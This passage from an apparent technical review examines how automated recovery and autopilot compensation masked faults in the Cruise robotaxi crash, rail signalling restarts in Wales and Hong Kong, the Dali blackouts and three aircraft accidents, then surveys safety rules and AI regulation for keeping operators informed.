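Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023. It wrote that with the update, the car in the October crash "would have remained stationary". The recall report does not explain how the new software decides whether to stay put or pull over, and it gives no test results. If the change covers only a person lying low in front of the car, the software might still make the same error with a cyclist or a child in another position. If it covers every uncertain collision, cars will block lanes more often.

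Blocked lanes were a serious problem for Cruise before the crash. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, clogging narrow streets. Koopman suspects that criticism of such strandings encouraged designers to move cars out of the way quickly after a collision. Tandon and colleagues also describe driverless cars in Austin that stopped in severe weather, partly blocked traffic and a ramp, and limited other drivers' view ahead.

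Exponent's timeline shows that the dragging began when the car moved again after its first stop, which contradicts the same survey's use of the crash as an example of harm from a sudden stop. Having cars pull over more often to avoid blocking streets would therefore create more occasions for this kind of injury.

Staying put is most dangerous where other traffic is fast or has little warning, such as just beyond a bend on a motorway. If a robotaxi has scraped a lorry there and no pedestrians have been nearby, pulling over is probably safer. If it has hit an unidentified object at low speed in a city street, it should usually stay where it is. A rule based only on the side of the impact cannot distinguish these situations well. Koopman proposes that in both cases the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, must be unambiguous before the car moves.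 This requires either sensors that cover the area under and close to the car or a person who can check that area.

A more recent crash shows how the cautious sequence can work. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked to a stop in its lane and stayed there. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

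This was an easier case than the Cruise crash. The child got up and walked to the kerb, so nobody was under the car when it moved, and waiting in the lane did little harm on a 25 mph street in daylight. The same wait could be much more dangerous on a fast road or during a backlog of requests like the one in San Francisco.

### How often might this happen?

The recorded data from the Cruise crash are strong evidence of how an automated recovery can injure someone when no sensor or computer has broken. They do not show how much of the woman's injury the dragging caused, because she had already been hit twice. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse, while California's suspension order says only that it "may have caused" further injury.

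A single crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. If such crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million. Even this wide range may be misleading, because investigators studied Cruise only after the crash, and a company with similar software and no such crash would have attracted no attention.

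Cruise reviewed past driving data and ran simulations for about three weeks, then estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions a year. Cruise's estimate uses more information than one based on the single crash, but it depends on how well the simulations represent a person lying against or under a car, a situation the original software handled badly.

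Federal investigators reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians among them, three of which caused injuries. It does not give the number of times a car wrongly pulled over or wrongly stayed in place. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, partly because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving systems remained on public roads. The updated software therefore has no record in driverless service to show whether it corrected the error or how many lanes it would have blocked.

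## Railway and ship investigations of restarts and backup systems

After its collision, the Cruise robotaxi could still drive, but its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. Two railway signalling systems failed in a similar way when their computers resumed control of trains without some of the data used to protect people. The container ship Dali had the opposite problem in 2024, because its crew had to do much of the recovery from a power failure by hand. Neither the railway systems nor the ship used AI.

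### A restart that lost the speed limits

The Cambrian lines in Wales use radio instead of signals beside the track. A computer at the control centre in Machynlleth sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. These appear on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. A train takes 24 seconds to cover 200 metres at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

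Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of route that the computer had already given to another train. Engineers had programmed the computer to restart in such a conflict, because a controlled restart is safer than an unpredictable response. The three trains in the area received no permission to proceed during the restart. Service resumed at about 11:19 p.m., but the computer no longer had the temporary speed limits.

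In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the loss to how the system stored its data. The signalling computer kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but temporary ones in memory that a restart erases. A separate server, on which signallers entered the temporary limits, was supposed to send them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped running.

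The most likely reason is a damaged entry in the server's database. The database stored each limit in two formats under the same identifier, and tests on a replica showed that the program stopped if the identifiers did not match. The program probably stopped when a standby server took over from the main one and read the damaged entry. If so, the automatic switch to the standby server had already disabled part of the next automatic recovery, the signalling computer's restart. Nobody noticed because the signalling computer still had the limits in its memory and kept sending them to trains until it restarted.

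### Why the signallers' screen was wrong

Signallers were meant to catch this kind of error. After every restart, they compared the limits on their screen with a printed list, then clicked a button to let trains run again. The designers relied on this check because they had built the server to a lower safety standard than the task required.

The check could work only if the screen showed what was in the signalling computer's memory. But the program that had stopped also supplied this information to the screen, so one fault disabled both the reload and the check on it (a common-cause failure). The screen received updates only when something changed, and with none arriving, it kept showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags indicating they were in force. The button to release the trains also became available, although the software should have blocked it.

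Automatic alarms did not help either. They monitored the server's data links to the equipment on either side, which were both still working, but not the program in between. The program did produce an error message, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

The only clue on the screen was how the flags came back. In a normal restart, they turn red, disappear and return one at a time as the computer confirms each limit. With the program stopped, they all came back at once, already green. Signallers had no instructions to watch for this, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual.

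The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had specified in writing that the screen must always match the signalling computer, but not that the information must reach the screen by a separate path. The engineers in Spain who built the software probably did not know this was necessary. Ansaldo was developing the same product for a French high-speed line, where it later moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart. It made the change so that track maintenance staff would not have to check the limits, and did not realise that it had also removed the weakness. Ansaldo considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers were checking the screen.

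### How a driver exposed the error

Three trains ran along the coast the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit on the approach to a level crossing near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported a fault with the cab display.

Drivers also receive the temporary limits in weekly notices, and this limit had been in place since 2014. RAIB suggests that drivers rely so heavily on the cab display that it may override what they remember from the notices. The driver's report was valuable because it compared the display with information from outside the computer system.

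A technician restarted the signalling computer, expecting it to reload the limits, but it did not. After several more attempts, staff deleted the server's database, typed the limits in again and sent out a test train to confirm that they appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m. In the process, staff lost the records that could have shown whether the database was damaged, so RAIB could only call database damage the probable cause.

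The control centre at first required staff to enter the temporary limits by hand and run a test train after every restart. It later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the transmitted data. The permanent fix stores the limits in memory that survives a restart. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the UK rail regulator, reports that this fix has been in use since May 2022 and that tests showed it had eliminated the 2017 failure. Stewart adds that tests cannot completely guarantee how software will behave.

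The letter also describes a different approach on HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel. The equipment that controls the track stores the speed limits, and the signallers' display reads them back from it when the display restarts. If the track equipment restarts, it automatically applies all the remotely controlled protections in its area. An error is then more likely to delay trains than to let them run too fast.

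### Hong Kong's third computer

In Hong Kong, designers had deliberately chosen not to copy the missing data to a backup. The city's rail operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new signalling system on its Tsuen Wan line on 18 March 2019, at night when no passengers were travelling. Three computers could control each section of the line. Computer A normally ran the trains, while computer B held the same data and could take over at once. Computer C, in another station with its own power supply, was for use if both A and B failed.

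If all three computers held identical data, a corrupted item that stopped A could also stop B and C. Computer C therefore received only some of A's data, ten times a second, and had to reconstruct the rest when it took over. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from the government department that regulates railway safety, lists six kinds of data that the system did not copy to C. The system used one of them to prevent two trains from entering the same crossover, a short track that connects two lines.

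The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, originally programmed A and B to send C everything. In June 2017 it discovered that this did not match the design, and it changed the software the following month. MTR's investigation, published in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), found three mistakes in that change. The contractor did not document that C would no longer receive the crossover data, so nobody planned a test for this. A programming error stopped C from reconstructing the data. The software also did not prevent C from taking control without that data.

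### Ten minutes from switchover to collision

At about 2:34 a.m., staff switched off computers A and B to simulate a double failure. Computer C took over, cancelled every train's route and stopped all the trains, as its designers intended. A controller then told the trains one by one to depart, and the backup seemed to be working.

At 2:44 a.m., C set a route into Central station for one train while another was leaving over the same crossover. Both trains were driving automatically. One driver saw the other train and applied the emergency brake, but too late. The incoming train was travelling at 19 km/h when it hit the side of the other, which was moving at 31 km/h. Both drivers were discharged from hospital the same day. MTR's investigators concluded that the controller could hardly have reacted in the few seconds available.

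Staff had tested the switchover several times since October 2018, and C had taken control successfully. But EMSD found that the contractor had never fully tested how C would handle conflicting routes after both other computers had failed, so the earlier tests had not shown that C could keep trains apart. MTR used 34 trains in the rehearsal to imitate the rush hour, which made a conflict more likely, but one could have occurred with only two trains.

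### How an extra backup added a way to fail

MTR had asked for the third computer to reduce service interruptions. Thales's standard design had two, and EMSD's consultants found that nobody had clearly shown the need for a third. With only two computers, a double failure would presumably have left the trains standing until staff moved them under manual procedures. That would have been slow and had its own risks, but this programming error could not then have caused a collision.

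The third computer, C, needed new software that ran only after both A and B had failed. An error in that software could go unnoticed through months of normal operation. Copying all the data would have avoided this error, but it would also have let corrupted data disable all three computers. If C had been designed not to take control until it had the crossover data, it could have remained independent of A and B without putting trains at risk, because the trains would have stayed where they were.

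MTR's independent safety assessor had warned in general terms in February and March 2019 that weaknesses in the contractor's development process made an unsafe incident unacceptably likely. However, the assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether it was safe to test, and it had identified no specific reason to stop the rehearsals. The regulator, EMSD, and MTR's investigators agreed on the programming error. In its summary of the findings, EMSD added that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on the contractor. MTR's account largely left out this criticism.

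### The Dali's two blackouts

The Dali, a 300-metre container ship, lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) reconstructs the recovery second by second.

The ship's generators supplied a high-voltage network. One of two transformers fed power from it to a low-voltage network, which ran the lights, most of the steering pumps, and the pumps for fuel and cooling water. A badly fitted label had kept a signal wire from going fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut off the transformer in use.

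| Time (a.m.) | Event | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | Low-voltage power fails | Loose wire |
| 1:25:08 | Main engine shuts down | Automatic |
| 1:25:58 | Low-voltage power returns | Electrician closes breakers |
| 1:26:10 | Emergency generator connects | Automatic |
| 1:27:04 | Both networks lose power | Generators run short of fuel |
| 1:27:07 | High-voltage power returns from a standby generator | Automatic |
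| 1:27:36 | Low-voltage power returns | Electrician closes breakers |
| 1:27:56 | Fuel pump restarts | Engineer goes to the pump |
| 1:29:09 | Ship hits the pier | |

The crew could set the transformer breakers to automatic or manual, and no rule or company policy required either. The breakers were in manual mode, and the ship was without low-voltage power for 58 seconds. In automatic mode, the second transformer would have taken over after about 10 seconds.

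The crew had been supplying fuel to the two running generators with a flushing pump, which was meant for cleaning out fuel pipes during maintenance. The pumps designed to supply the generators had spares and restarted automatically when power returned. The flushing pump had no spare and did not restart by itself, so someone had to go down two decks by torchlight to restart it. With that pump stopped, the generators ran short of fuel about two minutes after the first blackout, which caused the second.

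### What more automation could have changed

Setting the breakers to automatic would have given the crew more time to restart the main engine. According to NTSB, it would not have prevented either blackout. It also would not have kept the engine running, because the engine shut down after 8 seconds, before the second transformer could have taken over. The engine's cooling pumps restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returns, which left the crew 21 seconds before the second blackout. With automatic switching, they would have had about 69 seconds, assuming the second blackout came at the same moment. NTSB does not say whether that would have been enough to restart the engine and steer clear of the pier.

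Using the proper fuel pumps would have made a clearer difference, because they would have restarted when the electrician restored power, and the fuel shortage that caused the second blackout would probably not have occurred. The Waterways Journal quotes the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, as saying that using the flushing pump "sacrificed both redundancy and automation". The company has an interest in blaming the crew's practice, but the NTSB also found it inappropriate.

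An automatic shutdown made the situation worse. It stopped the main engine when the cooling pump lost power, to protect the engine from damage. The crew on the ship's bridge had six seconds to cancel the shutdown, in the dark and with alarms sounding. Cancelling it would have kept the engine running at reduced speed. The shipbuilder had configured the shutdown to meet the rules of a classification society (an organisation that sets technical standards for ships). The NTSB concluded that it endangered the ship and recommended that the operator remove it from similar vessels. A shutdown that protects an engine in the open sea can cause far more damage than it prevents when the ship is about a kilometre from a bridge.

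The emergency generator started automatically but took 70 seconds, longer than the 45 seconds international rules allow. It could not start until a switch signaled that its ventilation damper was open, and the signal came late for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Requiring a check before recovery can begin therefore adds another part that can fail.

The crew had also had a warning, because the ship had lost power twice in port the day before. The second blackout happened because nobody had restarted the flushing pump in time. While restoring power after the first, the electrician switched from the transformer that the ship had used for at least seven months to the other one. The ship sailed using this other transformer, whose breaker circuit contained the loose wire. Changing transformers had restored power in port, so the crew had no obvious reason to suspect the equipment.

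### When to restart and when to wait

| Case | What recovered | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian line | Permission for trains to run | Temporary speed limits |
| Hong Kong | Automatic control of trains | Protection at the crossover |
| Dali, after the first blackout | Low-voltage power | Fuel supply to the generators, and propulsion |

The trains in Wales and Hong Kong were already stopped in a safe state when the danger arose, and keeping them there for a few more minutes to check the data would have done little harm. The Dali could not quickly reach a safe state because it was moving at about 9 knots and, without an engine, kept drifting towards the bridge. Faster automatic recovery would therefore have helped the ship, while the railways needed a check that kept trains stopped until the safety data were complete.

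It also matters what the recovery has to restore, because missing data are harder to notice than a stopped pump or a power failure. The crew of the Dali knew at once that the lights had gone out. The Welsh signallers and the Hong Kong controller each saw a system that was running trains again. In Wales, a line with missing speed limits looked the same as one that needed none, and in Hong Kong the computer still set routes without its crossover data.

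An AI planner could lose information in the same way if it restarted from an old copy of the plant records, and a validator using the same copy might not catch the error (see the theory section). These three cases do not show how often this would happen, but the problem does not depend on how the software makes its decisions.

### Why accident reports give a biased picture

Investigators rarely examine a recovery that works. The Cambrian signalling computer was restarting 10 to 12 times a year in 2017, and more often in its early years. It had been fully in service since 2011, so it had probably restarted more than 60 times before the incident. RAIB found that all the limits had reloaded correctly in the previous restart, on 27 September, but it had reason to check only because the next restart failed.

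This selection can make a reliable system look dangerous. Suppose that automatic recovery handles 10,000 faults and fails in 100 of them, while manual recovery handles 100 faults and fails in 10. If investigators report every failure but no successes, automatic recovery will appear in ten times as many reports, even though its failure rate is a tenth as high. To see this, readers would also need to know about the 9,900 automatic and 90 manual successes.

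The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because investigators never hear about some failures. If the fourth driver on the Cambrian line had said nothing, trains might have kept running too fast until signallers next tried to change a speed limit and received an error message. The Dali's two blackouts in port attracted attention only after the ship hit the bridge. Masked faults are especially likely to be missing from accident reports.

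Even a detailed report can make a contributing factor look more dangerous than it usually is. The NTSB found at least one other ship that used its flushing pump in the same way. The practice may be unsafe even if many ships follow it without an accident, but investigators cannot tell from one collision how much it raises the risk. They would need to know how many ships use the pump this way, how often those ships lose power, and how many recover in time.

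Engineers can use a single investigation report to check other systems for the same weakness, even without knowing how common it is. To compare automatic with manual recovery, they would also need records of the restarts and switchovers that nobody had reason to investigate.

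## Aircraft accidents in which automation compensated for a fault

Masked faults usually appear in accident reports only after the automation can no longer compensate for them. This happened in three aircraft accidents in which flight recorders captured how much the automation was compensating. The autopilot counteracted a dead engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985, the effects of ice on a Comair turboprop in 1997, and uneven engine thrust on a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 in 2021. In the Sriwijaya Air accident, the automatic throttle was making the thrust more uneven. None of the automation in these accidents used AI.

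The autopilot on these aircraft turns the same control wheel that the pilots use to roll left or right, so the wheel's position shows how much correction the autopilot is applying.

| Flight | What the autopilot was correcting | Cues still visible | Margin left | What the crew did or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Pull of a dead engine | Turned wheel, falling airspeed, attitude display | Autopilot at its limit; rudder unused | Watched the airspeed and missed the bank |
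| Comair 3272 | Roll caused by ice | Wheel turned against the turn, attitude display | Recoverable by lowering the nose | Added power but left the autopilot on |
| Sriwijaya 182 | Uneven thrust | Separated thrust levers, engine gauges, attitude display | Autopilot at its limit; pilots could turn the wheel further | Missed the uneven thrust and the changing bank |

### A dead engine at 41,000 feet

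China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising towards California on 19 February 1985, with 274 people on board, when its right outer engine failed to speed up with the other three. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the problem began at about 10:11 a.m., and the engine stopped producing power at 10:12:42. Uneven thrust from the remaining engines then turned the nose to the right.

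Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it used the ailerons and spoilers, surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. It held the course by keeping the left wing slightly low.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
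| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining control. Flying with one wing low also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. Control surfaces have less effect at lower speed. In a simplified calculation, their effect grows with the square of airspeed, so balancing a constant pull takes a wheel angle of

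δ = δ₀(v₀/v)²,

where δ₀ is the angle needed at speed v₀. If 20 degrees are enough at 243 knots, the autopilot needs 23.3 degrees at 225 knots, which is more than it could apply. The loss of speed would have exhausted its control even if the pull of the engines had stayed the same.

The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. By then, the autopilot had been at or near its limit for 67 seconds. The captain did not know how steeply the aircraft was banked and, according to the recorder, turned the wheel as far as 59 degrees to the right, which probably made the situation worse. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the horizon came back into view. Parts of the tail had broken off. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

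The autopilot had reached its limit, but the pilots could turn the wheel further and had not used the rudder at all. The remedy in the captain's training manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot. The crew had time to do this while the autopilot was compensating, but they did not.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". It made no recommendations in its report. Norman later used the case to argue for better feedback from automation (see the theory section).

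### Ice that the pilots could not feel

On 9 January 1997, a thin, rough layer of ice formed on the wings of Comair Flight 3272 as it approached Detroit in cloud. The pilots may not have been able to see the ice. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) describes what happened after a controller told them to slow to 150 knots and turn left.

The autopilot began the turn at 3:54:05 p.m. It was designed to bank no more than about 27 degrees in this mode. At 23 degrees it began turning the wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the bank kept increasing. For about 15 seconds, the wheel moved opposite to the turn. The captain noticed the low speed and called for power, but neither pilot commented on the wheel or the bank.

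At 45 degrees of bank, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, because its sensors become less accurate in extreme attitudes. This released the control wheel, which swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left in less than two seconds. The aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots reacted within a second but could not recover, and all 29 people on board died.

The disconnection therefore left the pilots with a difficult situation and also removed the correction that was slowing the roll. According to simulations, they could have kept control by lowering the nose at almost any time before the disconnection.

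They had little reason to think the margin was so small. Without ice, a similarly loaded aircraft at 150 knots would have been flying 36 knots above its stall speed, the speed below which the wings cannot provide enough lift. The ice had removed much of this margin, and the stall warning system did not account for ice.

The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed that they needed more and more force to hold the bank. With the autopilot engaged, pilots holding the wheel lightly might have felt it move, but not the growing force. The NTSB compared the crash with a later incident on the same aircraft type, Westair Flight 7233. The Westair pilots felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot before the aircraft reached an unusual attitude. The aircraft rolled from side to side and lost 600 feet, but they recovered.

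The comparison supports taking over early, but the disconnection was not the only difference. The Westair crew said they had switched on the rubber boots that inflate to break ice off the wings, which the Comair crew had not. On the other hand, the Westair aircraft had been below its target speed for about three and a half minutes, compared with 10 seconds for Comair.

### What changed for autopilots in icing

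Regulators already knew that an autopilot could hide the effects of ice. After an ATR 72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited autopilot use in icing on the ATR 72 and the related ATR 42. Operators were exempt if they modified the aircraft or adopted other procedures and training. In 1996 Comair's manuals prohibited autopilot use in icing from unusually large droplets, warning that the autopilot "may mask cues that indicate adverse changes in handling characteristics".

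This rule offered little protection because it applied only once the crew had recognised the danger, which is hard to do. Pilots cannot reliably judge the size of droplets and may not notice a thin layer of ice.

The NTSB therefore recommended a simpler rule, that pilots of turboprop airliners disconnect the autopilot whenever they switch on the anti-icing systems. Pilots switch these systems on when they enter conditions where ice could form, so they would not have to detect the ice first. However, flying by hand adds work during a busy approach. The NTSB itself objected to an alternative, a setting that limits the autopilot to gentler turns, partly because pilots would have to keep reselecting it.

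The NTSB also recommended an audible warning when an aircraft exceeds the bank or pitch its autopilot is allowed to command. The Comair aircraft had no such warning between about 27 and 45 degrees of bank. A separate system called out "bank angle" at 50 degrees, after the autopilot had disconnected. Its manufacturer originally chose 40 degrees, but the FAA required the higher threshold to avoid needless warnings in training. The manufacturer told investigators that a lower threshold, active only while the autopilot was on, would be relatively simple to add.

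The FAA took a different approach with the Mitsubishi MU-2, another turboprop. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes a 2000 order requiring a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can raise the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, which forces the pilot to take over in time to prevent the stall. The article asks why the FAA considered this important for the MU-2 but not for the ATR 72 or the type Comair was flying, so the protection evidently still differed between aircraft in 2009.

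### A monitor that noticed too late

FlightGlobal reports that in 2001 the FAA ordered new automatic-throttle computers for older Boeing 737s after incidents in which the thrust levers slowly moved apart and the aircraft banked excessively. The new computers included a "cruise thrust split monitor", which disconnects the automatic throttle if the engines' thrust differs too much and the autopilot is using the spoilers to counter the resulting roll.

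Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 had this equipment when it left Jakarta on 9 January 2021. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces much of the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. As the aircraft climbed, it needed less thrust, so the automatic throttle began to pull back both thrust levers. The right lever did not move, probably because of friction or binding in its mechanical linkage. The automatic throttle pulled the left lever back further to compensate.

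This reduced total thrust as required, but the right engine was then producing much more thrust than the left. The aircraft tended to roll left, while the autopilot was trying to turn right and moved the control wheel further to the right.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | Left thrust lever starts moving back; right lever stays put |
| 07:39:19 | Left engine at 81.5% of its reference speed and falling; right engine still near 92% |
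| 07:39:40 | Monitor should disconnect the automatic throttle; aircraft still banked 15° right |
| 07:39:48 | Wings about level |
| 07:39:54 | Aircraft banked 7° left |
| 07:40:10 | Automatic throttle disconnects |

The monitor could work only if the spoiler reading was at least 2.5 degrees. Boeing calculated that the spoilers had reached 3.7 degrees at 07:39:40, but the sensor probably read less than 2.5. At about the time of the disconnection, someone turned the wheel further than the autopilot could. This raised the spoilers and apparently brought the reading above the threshold, and the monitor then worked, 30 seconds late.

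KNKT could not determine why the reading was low. The sensor may have been faulty or wrongly adjusted, or a linkage may have been damaged. A fault in the throttle computer is less likely, because the monitor had also acted late in a similar event on the same aircraft in March 2020, when a different throttle computer was installed. The recorder did not store the spoiler position, so Boeing calculated it from the wheel position, assuming that the controls were correctly adjusted. The calculated position is less certain than the recorded lever and engine data.

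The monitor was designed to handle an invalid spoiler reading by assuming that the spoilers had moved far enough, so it could still disconnect the throttle. It had no protection against a valid-looking reading that was too low. The airline had never checked the adjustment of the spoiler sensors because the maintenance rules had never required it.

Disconnecting the autothrottle stops it from moving the levers but leaves them where they are, so the thrust stays unequal. An earlier disconnection would have left a smaller imbalance, but the crew would still have had to correct it. After the late disconnection, nobody moved the levers for nine seconds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 62 people on board.

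The wheel was turned to the right, where the pilots expected the aircraft to go, while the aircraft was rolling left. KNKT suggests that this and poor monitoring of the attitude display may have led the pilot to believe the aircraft was rolling too far right and to correct in the wrong direction. The position of a control shows how much the automation is correcting, but a pilot who doesn't also check how the aircraft is responding can misinterpret it.

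### Was the real failure in monitoring, training or maintenance?

One could reasonably object to blaming masking on the grounds that the crews had the information they needed. This objection is strongest for the China Airlines accident, where more than three and a half minutes passed between the start of the engine trouble and the disconnection of the autopilot. The captain's attitude display was next to the airspeed indicator, and the training manual described the correct response. The NTSB also considered fatigue, since the upset happened at about 2 a.m. Taipei time, but did not find that it had impaired the captain's performance.

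Maintenance is an equally strong part of the objection in the Sriwijaya case. Pilots had reported problems with the automatic throttle 65 times since 2013. Engineers mostly cleaned connectors and replaced parts, and never examined the mechanical linkage where KNKT located the probable fault. TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) notes that the aircraft could legally fly without a working automatic throttle because pilots can move the levers by hand. Switching the system off until it was repaired would have prevented this sequence of events.

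KNKT also found that there was no national standard for training pilots to prevent and recover from such upsets. In a Dutch simulator study, *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), ten Airbus A330 crews faced a fuel leak of 1.5 kilograms a second while faults in the automatic fuel system obscured it. Better knowledge of the system and its procedures, combined with a suitable level of trust in the automation, was associated with better performance. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much better the crews would have done without the misleading automation.

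However, the pilots' failure to notice the thrust levers moving apart was not unusual. Flight data showed that the levers on the Sriwijaya aircraft had moved apart seven times before. In interviews, none of the pilots said they had noticed until another indication drew their attention. In later simulator tests, pilots also missed the lever movement until they scanned the engine instruments, though those in Jakarta had enough time to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its intended path. Better monitoring might have saved Flight 182, but the position of the levers was a poor warning.

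The objection is weakest for Comair. The control wheel and bank gave only subtle cues until about eight seconds before the upset, when the pilots were dealing with their speed. The NTSB judged that these cues were probably not enough to prompt the necessary action. It criticised the pilots for accepting 150 knots in icing conditions without extending the flaps, which would have helped the aircraft fly slowly, but found that the probable cause lay in the FAA's certification standards, its oversight of de-icing procedures and its failure to require adequate minimum speeds.

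Poor monitoring and masking can contribute to the same accident, as the NTSB found for China Airlines. The recorder data also show how much earlier a warning could have come. An alarm at half the autopilot's limit would have given the China Airlines crew at least 100 seconds before the disconnection. A working monitor on the Sriwijaya aircraft would have acted 30 seconds sooner, during what was still an ordinary right turn. For Comair, a warning at the autopilot's bank limit would have given the crew only about eight more seconds, so hand-flying or a higher speed might have helped more.

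The same kind of warning could be useful with a learned controller, because valves and control surfaces have measurable limits whatever software moves them.

### How often does compensation end safely?

None of the three investigation reports gives the number of flights on which automation compensated for a similar fault and the crew landed normally, though they do mention earlier events that ended safely. The China Airlines engine had lost thrust twice in the four days before the accident, and crews restarted it at a lower altitude both times. The logbook entries do not record whether the autopilot was correcting for the lost thrust or how much control remained. Comair's aircraft type had six icing events before the crash that were serious enough for someone to record.

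The seven earlier lever splits on the Sriwijaya aircraft are the closest thing to a count of cases in which compensation ended safely. Including the accident, one of the eight known splits ended in a crash. If every split had carried the same independent risk of a crash, the 95% confidence interval for that risk would be about 0.3% to 53%. The true uncertainty is greater because the splits differed in severity and because investigators looked only after a crash, as they did with the Cruise robotaxi.

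Many safe outcomes also go unreported. The crew in the March 2020 event recovered and continued the flight, but did not report it to the company or enter it in the maintenance log. Nine of eleven pilots who answered a survey had encountered icing near Detroit on the day of the Comair crash, but only one had reported it at the time. The number of flights through ice is therefore uncertain, and the number on which an autopilot was compensating for it is even more uncertain.

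Airlines could produce a better estimate from routine flight recordings. They could count how often an autopilot held the wheel beyond half its limit for more than a few seconds, then check how each flight ended and whether the crew had noticed. They would first need reliable recordings. The NTSB found abnormal flight-control readings on seven of the eight recorders it had reviewed from Comair's aircraft type.

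## Rules proposed to keep operators informed and in control

Engineers, accident investigators and governments have proposed six rules that could prevent many of the failures described so far. They cover what operators can see, when a person has to act, how to keep backups independent and how to cope when many machines need help at once. As of December 2026, plants that use AI have to follow few of these rules, but robotaxi companies in California already have to meet detailed requirements.

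### Which rules are law

IEC 61511 is the main safety standard for chemical plants. It covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that shut down a process when ordinary control fails. The standard is voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires it, though many regulators treat it as good practice.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance published jointly by nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

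The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The 2027 date applies to AI used in critical infrastructure (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). The Act leaves most requirements for cars, aircraft, trains and ships to those industries' own laws.

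California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced its current rules for driverless vehicles in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The Texas Legislature set that state's conditions in *S.B. No. 2807*, and TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives the dates. The UN has an older regulation for cars that steer themselves with a driver on board, and in June 2026 it approved rules for fully autonomous driving. New UN vehicle regulations take effect only after a six-month period for objections, so the June rules probably bind nobody yet. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032.

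| Source | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires it |
| Joint guidance (CISA and others) | AI in industrial control | Voluntary |
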